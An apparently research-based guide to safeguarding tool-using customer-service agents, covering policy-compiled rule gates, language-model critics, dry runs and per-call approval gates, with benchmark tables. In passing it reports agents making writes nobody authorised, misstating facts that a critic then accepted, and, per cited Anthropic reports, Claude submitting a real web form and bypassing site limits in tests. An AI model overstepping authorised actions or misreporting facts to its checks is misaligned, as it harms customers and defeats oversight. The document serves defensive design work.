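The most useful safeguard is probably a set of test cases written by someone who knows the policy but hasn't seen the rules. Each case should have a definite answer, and some should be legitimate requests that closely resemble forbidden ones, like the cabin upgrade. Comparing two translations of the policy also helps, but less if the same person or model wrote both.

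### Clauses that resist translation

Besides the compensation rule, which needs a critic to interpret what the customer said, several clauses have no good translation into a rule about a tool call:

| Clause | Difficulty | What a builder can do |
|---|---|---|
| List the details of a change before asking for a yes | A program can't easily tell whether a free-text list is complete | Have software write the list |
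| Cancel only for a reason that the insurance covers | The reason exists only in the conversation | Have the customer choose a reason from a menu |
| Make no subjective recommendations | It concerns messages, not tool calls | Keep it in the prompt and review transcripts |
| Grant a cancellation that the customer is entitled to | A wrong refusal involves no call | Review refusals afterwards |

Other clauses can be translated into rules but are ambiguous. The airline's agent must get an explicit yes before it changes the booking database, but the policy doesn't make clear whether one yes covers two changes listed together. NOMOS accepts each yes for one write only. In one conversation, the customer confirmed a booking, the call failed because of a data-format error, and the agent tried again. The gate blocked the retry because the failed call had used up the confirmation, so the agent transferred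 the customer to a human. A company may prefer this strict reading for payments, but the company should decide that, not the person or model that writes the rule.

Policies also contain instructions about procedure rather than outcome. The retail policy tells the agent to collect all the items to be changed into a list before making the call. NOMOS compiled this into a rule that refuses calls with an item-count mismatch, which is a different requirement.

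A register should list each policy clause with the rule that enforces it or the reason no rule does. ToolGuard's archive of uncheckable clauses provides part of such a register. Without one, a clause the compiler overlooked looks the same as one a builder deliberately left to the prompt.

### When the policy changes

The obvious response to a new policy is to compile the whole document again, but that can change rules that have nothing to do with the revision. Yu and colleagues ran their extraction on the same documents twice with the same model. One run produced ten airline rules and five retail rules, and the other produced eight and four. It is safer to recompile only what changed:

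```
update_rules(old_policy, new_policy, rules):
    changed = clauses that differ between the two policies
    retire the rules that came from changed clauses
    draft and test rules for the new wording
    run the structural checks on the complete set
    replay recent conversations with the old and new rules
    have a person review every call whose verdict differs
    load the new rules and the new prompt together
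```

When a policy changes, reviewers can find the affected rules only if each rule is linked to its clause. They should also check clauses that refer to the changed ones, because a new definition of "business fare" may affect rules whose clauses have not changed.

After a policy change, a new rule may be right even if it refuses most of the calls in the replay, because the recorded conversations followed the old policy. The reviewer needs to check whether the company intended each new refusal. The prompt has to change at the same time as the rules, or the agent will keep promising things that the gate refuses.

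If an engineer fixes a generated guard by hand, the next compilation will overwrite the fix, so Zwerdling and colleagues want later rounds of generation to incorporate human changes. The simplest way is to correct the clause list or the examples and generate the guard again. With NOMOS, an engineer can edit the rule file itself, because the gate repeats most of the structural checks whenever it loads the file. It doesn't repeat the check for missing arguments, so an edit can still introduce that fault.

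Saved code can also go out of date. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* describes a component that adds ToolGuard to Langflow, a tool for building agents. The component has one mode that generates guards from the policy and another that reuses guards from an earlier run. A builder who edits the policy but stays in the reuse mode will presumably keep the old guards. Storing a fingerprint of the policy text with the guards would prevent this, since the gate could check it against the current policy and not start if they don't match.

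An old policy may still apply to some customers. If an airline extends its cancellation period from 24 to 48 hours for tickets bought from 1 January, the gate needs both rules and must choose between them by purchase date. It can drop the old rule once nobody holds a ticket bought before 1 January.

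## Using a language model to judge tool choice and intent

A gate could enforce every clause of the airline's policy and still let the agent refund $192 to a customer who wanted travel credit, if the policy permits both. Only the conversation shows which one the customer wanted, and interpreting it takes a person or a language model.

### How often models choose the wrong tool

*PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 3,000 requests in Chinese, covering 63 tools. For 2,500 of the requests, the model should call at least one tool. The other 500 look like requests for a tool, but the model should not call it, for example because the request goes beyond what the tool can do.

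| Model | Missed a needed tool | Called a tool it should have left alone | Right tool, wrong arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 33% | 17% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 24% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 29% | 18% |

The first column includes calls to a different tool and replies with no call. The rates are high partly because the researchers looked for difficult requests. They rated a request in the second group as hard if a reference model failed it on every attempt. With more easy requests and fewer hard ones, GPT-5.4's rate of unwanted calls fell from 33% to 4%, so a company can't use this table to predict the error rate of its own service.

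Models also call a tool when no available tool fits. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tested models on the part of the BFCL benchmark in which every tool is irrelevant to the request. The leading models called no tool in 80.2% of cases on average, and the open-source models in 62.5%. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) gives an example from the same benchmark, in which a small model responded to a request about traffic laws in Texas by calling `lawsuit_search`. Models trained specifically on function calling made this kind of mistake in only 6 to 17 of 240 cases, so training can probably make it much rarer.

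Models are most likely to call the wrong tool when the request contains the details needed to fill in that tool's parameters. When *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026) paired requests with irrelevant tools at random, the models called the tool at most 0.16% of the time. When the request contained such details, the rate reached 41.86%, and 90.44% for the closest fits. A refund function and a travel credit function probably take almost the same arguments, which makes them easy to confuse.

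Rewriting the prompt may not do much to stop a model from choosing the wrong tool. In *Looking Is Not Picking*, Chen (2026) found that when models chose wrongly on BFCL, they attended most to the correct tool's description 80% of the time, compared with 21% by chance. Moving or repeating the correct tool in the prompt fixed at most 23% of the failures, while changing the model's internals at the point where it turns what it has read into a choice fixed 59% to 91%. These were fairly small models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. A builder who rents a model from a provider usually can't change its internals, so the practical option is to check the choice afterwards.

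Builders can find out which tools their agent confuses by adding decoy tools. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (2026) describes look-alike tools that each expose one weakness in the agent's reasoning when it calls them.

### How a critic works

PolicyGuard, a critic built by Kang and colleagues, judges whether each call the agent proposes to one of the airline's six write tools complies with the policy. It receives the call, the full policy, a checklist for that tool, and the conversation, including tool results. The software shortens any message over 1,500 characters.

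A language model writes the checklists once, before the agent starts work. It sorts the tools into read and write tools, lists the requirements for each write tool, and compares each list with the policy. Some requirements need evidence from a read call, such as a flight search before a booking. Others need evidence from the conversation, such as the customer accepting or declining an offer of insurance.

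The critic marks each requirement as met or not met, gives a verdict, and writes one to three sentences telling the agent what to do next. Its instructions tell it to trust only facts confirmed by tool results, and to treat a step as not done if there is no sign of it. Here is an invented verdict on the refund call, with the amount corrected:

```
issue_refund("K7Q2MD", 19200, "card_4411")

customer identified                     MET
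reservation read                        MET
customer asked for money back           NOT MET
customer agreed to the amount           NOT MET

VERDICT: BLOCK
MESSAGE: The customer asked for travel credit. Tell them the
amount, get their agreement, and use the travel credit tool.
```

The checklist is advisory, so the critic can allow a call with an unmet item if the full policy doesn't require that item in the situation. This turned out to matter a lot on the 26 airline tasks that call for a change:

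| What GPT-5.4 had as a critic | Success in one attempt |
|---|---|
| No critic | 43% |
| Policy without a checklist | 26% |
| Binding checklist without the policy | 29% |
| Policy and advisory checklist | 44% |

The critic did net harm with either document alone and roughly no harm with both. In a manual audit, the checklists fully covered 34 of the policy's 43 requirements, partly covered eight and missed one. Five of the 48 checklist items were stricter than the policy in some way. The checklists also gave gold members in business class three free bags instead of the policy's four. A critic that also has the policy can detect such errors, but it may not.

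### PolicyGuard's results

Kang and colleagues tested three agents, each with a critic that used the same model as the agent, and compared PolicyGuard with code written by IBM's ToolGuard. These are the pass^4 results on the 50 airline tasks:

| Agent | No check | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard | Gain from PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% | +12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% | +6 points |
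| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% | +12 points |

A gain of six points is only three tasks, but the gain across all three agents is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). It comes almost entirely from refusals. With the critic, every agent correctly refused in all four attempts at each of the 24 tasks that call for a refusal. Without it, GPT-5.4 and Gemini each did so on 18 of these tasks and Claude on 23. On the tasks that call for a change, successes barely changed, from 5, 13 and 6 to 5, 15 and 6. GPT-5.4 mini, a weaker agent, gained more, rising from 20% to 36% overall.

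The critic also stopped more violations than ToolGuard while blocking fewer calls:

| Agent | Violations stopped by ToolGuard | Violations stopped by PolicyGuard | Write calls blocked by ToolGuard | Write calls blocked by PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 15 | 14 of 14 | 74% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 79% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 16 | 18 of 19 | 71% | 58% |

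The violation counts are small, and they include every write call on a refusal task, with no check of the call itself. Most of the critic's blocks with GPT-5.4 (95 of 109) fell on tasks that call for a change, but success on those tasks didn't fall, perhaps because the agent can often do the missing step and try again. The critic also reduced near misses. With Claude, the share of executed write calls on these tasks that had skipped a required read fell from 14.7% to 4.2%. The drops for GPT-5.4 and Gemini were smaller, and ToolGuard increased the share for all three agents.

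The recovery makes conversations longer. On the tasks that call for a change, the agent and the customer normally exchanged 18 to 23 messages. PolicyGuard added 1.7 to 3.8 messages and ToolGuard added 3.9 to 5.8, probably because PolicyGuard's message names the missing step while ToolGuard returns a fixed error.

The critic made almost no difference outside the airline domain. Pass^4 rose from 59.6% to 60.5% in retail and from 19.3% to 20.2% in telecom, one extra task out of 114 in each. A critic that checks only write calls helps little when the tools already reject many forbidden calls, as in retail, or when agents often make mistakes before they propose a write, as in telecom.

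### What the critic got wrong

In one conversation, the Claude agent said that a gift card with a $200 balance would cover a fare difference of $192. The critic accepted this and let the call through, but the airline's tool refused it because the balance was too low. Since $200 is more than $192, at least one of the agent's figures must have been wrong. In another conversation, the Gemini agent said that a certain flight existed on the requested date. The critic accepted this too, but the tool could not find the flight.

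Neither call changed the records, because the tool happened to check the relevant fact. A tool without that check would have let both errors through. The critic's instructions warn it against values the user claims but don't specifically mention claims by the agent. Kang and colleagues suggest having the critic cite the tool result for each fact, or giving it a read-only tool to look the fact up. A gate can compare balances and prices itself, which is cheaper and more reliable.

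The critic also blocked calls that it should have allowed. The airline policy requires an explicit yes before any change. One customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and the Gemini critic blocked the call because the reply wasn't the single word "yes". In another case, the customer had already declined insurance, but the critic required the agent to offer it again with its cost and benefits. Without a critic, the agent passed each task in all four attempts. With the critic, it passed the first task once and the second twice, although other blocks may have contributed to the failures.

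A company can reduce such errors by adding examples of acceptable replies to the checklist and testing the critic on recorded conversations in which the customer clearly agreed. Such a test would quickly reveal whether the critic interprets "yes" too strictly.

Customers sometimes give the agent false information too. With the critic, pass^4 on the refusal tasks fell from 100% to 87.5% when simulated customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had already approved the request. The agent without a critic scored 75% whether or not customers made this claim.

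### Self-checking and independent checking

A simple alternative to a separate critic is to ask the agent to review its own calls. Kang and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.4, giving it the same policy and checklist as the critic. Pass^4 on the airline tasks rose by 4 points, from 46% to 50%, compared with 12 points for the separate critic. The critic was also GPT-5.4, so its advantage can't come from a better model. However, the difference between the two methods was four tasks, which may be partly luck, and a better review prompt might close some of the gap.

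*PolicyGuide* offers stronger evidence. Kang and colleagues put the map of required steps either in the agent's own prompt or in the hands of an external critic. These are the pass^4 results, with 40 tasks each for retail and telecom:

| Domain | Agent alone | Agent with the map | External critic with the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 48.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 57.5% | 35.0% | 72.5% |
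| Telecom | 25.0% | 32.5% | 67.5% |

The retail agent did worse with the map when it had to follow the map by itself. The external version also stored the agent's progress and could stop unauthorised writes, so the separate judge doesn't account for all of the improvement. Still, an agent seems to track its own compliance badly when it also has to talk to a customer and choose tools, whereas a critic only has to check compliance.

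### Asking narrower questions

A critic that judges the whole call against the whole policy has many ways to go wrong. SPARC, an IBM component, splits the judgement by type of issue. Wright, Tsay and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)*, describe it as one of ten components that builders can add to an existing agent. It runs three kinds of check before a call:

| Check | Method | Issues it looks for |
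|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | Code | Nonexistent tools, unknown or missing arguments, wrong types |
| Semantic | One or more language models | Wrong tool, invented values, values with no source, wrong format, unmet preconditions |
| Transformation | Automatic conversion | Mismatched units, currencies and date formats |

If SPARC rejects a call, the agent receives the type of issue, the evidence and a suggested correction. On the original τ-bench airline tasks, SPARC raised GPT-4o's success rate from 47.0% to 48.5% for a single attempt, and from 26.0% to 30.0% for succeeding in all four attempts (pass^4). These gains are small enough to be noise. SPARC is unusual in checking tool choice directly, but Wright and colleagues don't break the results down by issue, so it's unclear how many wrong tool choices it caught.

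*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google, restricts the language model even more. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's request and writes a rule for that one task. The rule lists the tool calls the agent may make and their order, and code enforces it. Where code can't decide something, the rule can call a language model to answer a yes/no question.

Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise a file of notes and email the summary to Alice. The rule allows the agent to read that file and then send one email to Alice's address. A language model receives only the notes and the draft, and checks whether the draft summarises the notes faithfully. This check can block the email, but it can't permit anything the rule forbids. If the model wrongly approves the draft, Alice gets a bad summary, but the agent still can't email anyone else.

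This method also comes closest to checking tool choice directly. If a customer asks for travel credit, a rule written from that request would presumably permit the credit function but not the refund function. The method works best when the user states the whole request at the start, which help-desk customers often don't do. It also doesn't resolve ambiguity. If the user says "reply to Bob" and two Bobs have written, the rule permits a reply to either.

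Agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 short tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with Sapien than without it. Some tasks failed because the model answered questions too literally. For example, it rejected an update to a "standing order" for rent because the records stored the rent as a one-time payment.

### Training a critic on verified examples

All of these critics are general-purpose models with instructions, but Shang and colleagues trained a model specifically to judge tool calls. In AgentPolicyForge, one model writes requests that should lead to a permitted or a forbidden call, and an agent that hasn't seen the policy responds. AgentPolicyForge runs each call in a simulated company whose records it can reset, and keeps the calls that executed. A language model then uses the policy and the recorded outcome to label each call as compliant or not, and code that encodes the rules filters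 out cases it can't decide. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, for ten rounds on balanced sets of these examples.

The trained critic sees only what would be available before a call runs. These are its results on new scenarios similar to the training ones, where half of the requests led to violations:

| Check | Violating conversations let through | Legitimate conversations refused or blocked |
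|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 with the policy in its prompt | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-6-luna as critic | 16.6% | 15.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as critic | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-14B as critic, before training | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-14B as critic, after training | 8.2% | 7.5% |

Training more than halved the violations that got through, but it also doubled the false blocks. Overall, the trained model roughly matches Claude Haiku 4.5. It lets through about two percentage points fewer violations and blocks about two percentage points more legitimate conversations. Every violation in the test breaks a rule that code can check using one call and the records, such as a limit on amounts. Shang and colleagues didn't compare their critic with a complete set of such checks, which would probably have done better. The trained critic makes more sense for a company whose rules exist only as text.

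### Errors that the agent and the critic share

A critic helps only when it gets right what the agent got wrong. Suppose the agent misjudges a share e of calls, the critic misjudges a share m, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The share of calls that both misjudge is

e × m + ρ × √(e(1 − e) × m(1 − m))

If the agent and the critic are each wrong on 10% of calls and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of calls, so the critic catches 90% of the agent's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5% of calls, and the critic catches 45%.

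The critic's errors can be correlated with the agent's because both models have the same weaknesses, or because the critic treats the agent's mistaken claims as true. The gift card error may well have the second cause. Removing the agent's messages from the critic's input would prevent this, but then the critic couldn't tell what a customer's "yes" referred to. A better option is to tell the critic that the agent's messages show what the agent told the customer but are not evidence about the records.

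To check tool choice, a builder could have a second model choose a tool from the conversation without seeing the agent's choice, and then compare the two. Ma and colleagues found that this kind of blind check works better for argument values, but none of these studies tested it on tool choice. Using a second model from a different company might also help, but Kang and colleagues always paired an agent with a critic from the same company, so their results don't show how much.

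Training data can also carry shared errors. In AgentPolicyForge, Claude models wrote the requests, proposed the calls and labelled the examples, so the trained critic may have learned their errors. Another copy, trained on labels generated by code, let through more violations than the original (11.4%) but blocked fewer legitimate conversations (6.5%).

### Cost and delay

PolicyGuard is cheap because most conversations contain only one or two write calls. It raised the average cost of an airline conversation with GPT-5.4 from 5.4 to 6.5 cents. PolicyGuide, which calls its critic after every customer message, costs about 40 cents per conversation.

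The delay is more noticeable:

| Agent and critic | Typical check | Average conversation without critic | Average conversation with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9 s | 32 s | 45 s |
| GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.4 mini as critic | 2.6 s | 32 s | 33 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.3 s | 39 s | 58 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.2 s | 68 s | 112 s |

The mini critic kept half of the 12-point gain, with a pass^4 of 52%, and added almost no delay. An eight-second wait before a payment seems acceptable in a chat but would be awkward on a phone call.

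Narrow questions are faster. Sapien's yes/no checks added 1.4 to 3.5 seconds per AgentDojo task, but writing the rule for each task took another 43 to 100 seconds, which is too long for a waiting customer.

### Choosing the threshold

The harm H from a wrong call and the cost B of a false block, which decide whether a gate is worth using, also set the threshold for a critic. If the critic gives a probability p that a call is wrong, it should block the call when

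p > B / (B + H)

If allowing a wrong call is as harmful as stopping a correct one, the threshold for stopping a call is a 50% chance that it is wrong. If allowing a wrong call is ten times as harmful, the threshold is about 9%, and at a hundred times it is about 1%. Using one threshold for all tools is therefore a poor choice, because a wrong refund usually does more harm than a wrong seat assignment.

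Language models are often badly calibrated, so a builder may prefer a few named levels to a probability. The critic in AgentPolicyForge chooses between pass, monitor, verify, modify and block, and only "block" stopped a call in the results above. It rated 96.7% of violating calls as "verify" or higher before training and 96.8% after, so much of the improvement came from calls that moved up to "block". The trained critic would still do better than the untrained one if the software blocked every call rated "verify" or higher, but a builder with an untrained critic should try a lower threshold before paying for training.

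The more calls a critic checks, the more likely it is to wrongly flag at least one. At its lower threshold, the trained critic flagged 5.3% of legitimate calls. If such errors were independent, a conversation with 15 checked calls would have a 56% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with about 5% for a conversation with one. Shang and colleagues saw this effect on VIOLA, a benchmark of multi-agent systems whose runs averaged about 15 calls. The critic wrongly blocked at least one call in 12 of the 18 compliant runs. This is a good reason to use the critic only for write calls and let code handle everything that code can decide.

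## Rehearsing an action and asking for confirmation

A critic that reads the refund call has to work out its effect. A rehearsal computes that effect, so a program, a critic or the customer can judge it before the airline pays anything.

| Method | What it detects | Where it departs from the real run |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's own dry-run option | Calls the tool would refuse, and the change it would make | The dry-run code may skip steps that the real code takes |
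| A copy of the database | Everything the tool does to the records | The copy goes out of date |
| A transaction that the software rolls back | The exact change to the live records | Emails and payments stay sent, and some database checks run only at the end |
| A simulated tool | Gaps and contradictions in the agent's plan | The simulator doesn't know the real records or undocumented rules |
| A list of planned changes | Changes the customer doesn't want | The customer can't verify the company's internal facts |

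With a dry-run option, the agent adds an argument such as `dry_run=true`, and the tool returns the result without saving it. The tool's developer must then maintain two code paths. If only the real path adds a cancellation fee, the preview shows the wrong total.

A rolled-back transaction avoids this because it makes the real change and then cancels it:

```
BEGIN;
UPDATE payments SET held_cents = held_cents - 192
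    WHERE reservation_id = 'K7Q2MD';
SELECT held_cents FROM payments
    WHERE reservation_id = 'K7Q2MD';    -- 19008
ROLLBACK;
```

The result includes the effects of triggers, which are small programs the database runs when a record changes, for example to update a loyalty balance. But some databases postpone certain checks until the commit, and a rollback skips those checks unless the builder forces them to run early. The transaction also locks the records it touches, so the software should roll it back before asking the customer anything.

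A rollback can't recall an email, so if the cancellation tool notifies the passenger, a careless rehearsal will tell someone that their trip is off. The builder can replace outside services with stand-ins that only record each request, or have the tool queue its messages until the commit. *Cordon* (2026) extends this idea to an agent's whole task, so that a check can examine all the pending effects together before anything irreversible happens. A rehearsal needs this isolation because agents do act on live systems during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes evaluation and internal runs in which Claude took actions such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

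### The refund in preview

Here is what a dry run of the original refund call could return:

```
issue_refund("K7Q2MD", 192, "card_4411")

                          before       after
Held by the airline      $192.00     $190.08
Refunded to card_4411      $0.00       $1.92
Travel credit              $0.00       $0.00
Booking                   active      active
Flight                  departed    departed
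```

The preview now clearly shows the $1.92 and that the money goes to a card, not to travel credit. It also shows that the flight has left and that the customer would keep an active booking. If K7Q2MD matches no booking, the dry run fails. If it belongs to someone else, the preview would expose that person's details, so the ownership check has to run before the preview.

A program can test the "after" column without knowing what kind of mistake to expect. After a full refund, the airline should hold $0.00. The call above fails that test, and a call that refunded ten times too much or nothing would also fail.

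The software should write the preview the customer sees from the dry run's result. If the agent writes it, the agent may say "I'll refund $192 to your card", and the customer will agree to that even though the call will pay $1.92.

### Observed effects and predicted effects

A model could also predict a call's effects instead of running it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these two approaches for coding agents, where a command's effects are often unclear from its text. For example, `make clean && make` deletes temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on a file that isn't shown in the command.

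Their program, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace and runs each command there with the network switched off. It then gives a language model a short report of changed files, attempted connections and reads of protected data. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result, so the command runs only once. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason for the rejection.

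The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asked for secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a counterpart with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| What the approving model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approving model | 71.6% | – |
| The conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
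| The conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predictions prevented at least as much harm as observations did, but they left the approver unsure, so it also blocked most of the harmless commands. Rehearsal added about half a second to each command the model allowed.

Seeing an action's effects doesn't make up for poor judgement. With a weaker model as the approver, seeing the effects cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The timing of this feedback matters too. Another system showed the agent its file changes after each command and left it to undo them, and 35.3% of dangerous tasks still ended in harm.

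Restoring a snapshot is safe when one agent has the workspace to itself. An airline can't do this with its live database, because restoring it would erase every booking that other customers had made since the snapshot. The airline has to use a transaction or a separate copy instead.

### Gecko's simulated tools

A company often can't copy or roll back a tool that belongs to someone else. *Gecko* replaces such tools with a simulator built from their descriptions. The agent's model plans the task in the simulator, in four stages:

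1. **Argument check.** Code verifies that the tool exists and that the arguments fit the schema. A helper model then compares each value with the tool's description. For example, it rejects "Apple Inc." if the tool needs a stock ticker.
2. **Simulated response.** The helper model writes a reply in the tool's output format that agrees with the earlier replies.
3. **Task state.** The helper model keeps a summary of what the calls have changed. If a cart holds three apples and the agent removes one, the state changes to two.
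4. **Feedback.** A judge model turns the request and any policy into a checklist and compares it with the state. If something is missing, the agent gets the list and tries again from the original state, up to three times.

When the judge accepts an attempt, the software adds the plan from that attempt to the user's message, and the agent starts again with the real tools. If no attempt passes, the agent works without a plan.

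In a test of single calls, the argument check accepted every correct call and caught every schema error, but it found only 63% to 71% of the semantic errors, depending on the helper model. Its instructions are to accept a value when in doubt, which probably explains both why it accepted every correct call and why it missed so many semantic errors. The judge recognised 91.3% of successful solutions with simulated responses, compared with 96.7% with real ones. It rejected 87.5% of failed solutions in both cases, so about one failed plan in eight would pass.

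These are the success rates without and with Gecko:

| Model | BFCL | τ²-bench retail | τ²-bench airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 58.9 → 67.6% | | |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66.2 → 73.8% | | |
| GPT-4o | 76.9 → 84.6% | 62.9 → 69.3% | 45.5 → 52.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | | 73.5 → 78.5% | 57.0 → 65.0% |
| GPT-5 | 61.9 → 66.1% | 81.6 → 84.6% | 63.0 → 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6 → 81.1% | 85.1 → 87.7% | 86.0 → 88.0% |
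| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.4 → 70.4% | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.0 → 85.2% | 85.1 → 88.2% | 72.5 → 76.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.4 → 72.9% | | |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.8 → 78.6% | | |

Gecko improves scores in all 19 comparisons, but some of the gains are small. GPT-5.5's two-point gain on the airline tasks amounts to four of 200 runs, which could easily be luck. GPT-5 scores below GPT-4o on BFCL, perhaps because the single-turn tasks accept only calls that exactly match the reference solution.

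Most of the benefit comes from the judge. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, Gecko raised GPT-4o's success rate from 61.0% to 72.0%. Removing the judge's feedback lowered it to 61.5%, while removing the task state lowered it to 68.0% and removing the argument check lowered it to 70.5%. Rehearsing also takes a lot of computation: GPT-5 mini used about three times as many tokens per airline task, although its real tool calls rose only from 6.7 to 7.8. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own work, needed 23.9 real calls and succeeded on 59.0% of tasks, compared with 65.0% for Gecko.

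The simulator can hide some of the errors that matter most. It is instructed to invent realistic data when it doesn't have the record being looked up, so a simulated lookup of K7Q2MD would return a plausible booking. On τ²-bench, Gecko avoided this by running read calls on the real database and simulating only the writes, which is better for a help desk. Simulated writes also succeed by default, so the agent discovers an undocumented rule only in the real run. Because the plan is only advice, Gecko doesn't stop the agent from making a wrong call afterwards.

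### Side effects of successful runs

A rehearsal can show that a call does what the user asked, but an agent may make other calls too. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures these side effects on 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the writes that the user has authorised. If W is the set of writes that went through and A is the authorised set, plus minor bookkeeping such as marking an answered email as read, the side effects are

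W \ A

which means the writes in W that are not in A. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint. Four of the 11 models tested also added a comment to a linked ticket, which nobody had requested. If the request is ambiguous, for example because two emails fit the description, A is empty and the agent should ask before it writes anything.

Side effects occurred in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The measure is slightly strict, because when three people reviewed a sample, a majority considered 6 of the 58 flagged writes authorised.

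The researchers then added one of two instructions to the prompt for 115 of the riskier tasks. The confirmation instruction told the agent to stop and ask before writing to anyone outside the organisation or changing something the user hadn't named. The preview instruction told it to list all its intended writes before making them.

| Model | Side effects: no instruction | Confirmation | Preview | Goal achieved: no instruction | Confirmation | Preview |
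|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 95.7% | 79.1% | 91.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2% | 12.2% | 20.0% | 93.9% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3% | 7.0% | 13.0% | 97.4% | 84.3% | 95.7% |

The preview instruction had a smaller effect on both measures, and its reduction in side effects was statistically significant only for Qwen. It didn't make the agent wait for an answer, so it could help only if the model noticed a mistake while writing the list.

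The lost goals overstate how much asking hurts performance. Of the 115 tasks, 45 are ambiguous and have no goal, so GPT-5.4's losses all came from the other 70, where its successes fell from 65 to 46. No simulated user answers the agent's questions, so an agent that asks on one of these 70 tasks fails it. Many of the 19 lost tasks probably ended with a question that a real user would have answered in a few seconds.

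### What one "yes" covers

The confirmation instruction left GPT-5.4 with side effects in six tasks, because a model can ignore an instruction. A gate can instead require a stored approval for each write:

```
ask(call, customer):
    effect = dry_run(call)
    show(effect)              # the software writes this text
    if customer agrees:
        save approval(call, effect, customer, time)

run(call, customer):
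    approval = find_unused(call, customer)
    if approval is missing or older than 10 minutes:
        REFUSE "ask the customer first"
    if dry_run(call) != approval.effect:
        ASK again with the new preview
    mark approval as used
    execute(call)
```

A person's approval applies to one exact call. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing the person the tool, item and recipient that the software has recorded, rather than the agent's description of them. It also recommends checking again if the arguments change after the person agrees. Otherwise an agent could send $500 after a customer approved a $50 refund.

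The second dry run checks the customer's approval against the current records, so if the fare went up while the customer was deciding, the customer sees the new price. The final change should still be a conditional write.

The gate accepts each approval only once, so an agent that repeats the call can't pay twice. To avoid NOMOS's problem with retries after a failed call, the gate can put arguments in a standard format before comparing them, and restore the approval when the tool confirms that nothing changed.

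One confirmation can reasonably cover a batch if the preview lists every change and the total, and the gate stores a separate approval for each call. A customer who says "just fix everything" hasn't approved any particular change. One rehearsal should run calls that depend on each other, like a cancellation and its refund, in order, so that the result for the second reflects the effect of the first.

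Long lists are risky because people skim them. If 2% of proposed changes are wrong, a list of ten contains at least one wrong change 18% of the time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested a compromise. As 48 people supervised agents on multi-step tasks, the agents stopped for checks at intermediate points chosen by a model of the expected time. The participants finished 13.54% faster than when they checked only at the end, and 39 of them preferred the intermediate checks. But a mistake in those tasks could be fixed by spending time to redo the work. An agent should always ask just before a payment, because the airline may not get the money back.

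### Approval fatigue

People who see many confirmation requests stop reading them. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands may be fine. But in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. A long record of approvals is therefore a poor reason to give an agent more freedom.

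*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in products are still just a raw command on a single line. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often offer only one alternative to constant prompts, a language model that approves actions with little or no user control.

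Better confirmation prompts help users. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about actions that an agent proposed. Half of the actions broke the user's instructions. Some did so only because of earlier steps, such as sending an approved recipient a file that the agent had built from private data.

| What the reviewer saw | Violations approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
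|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

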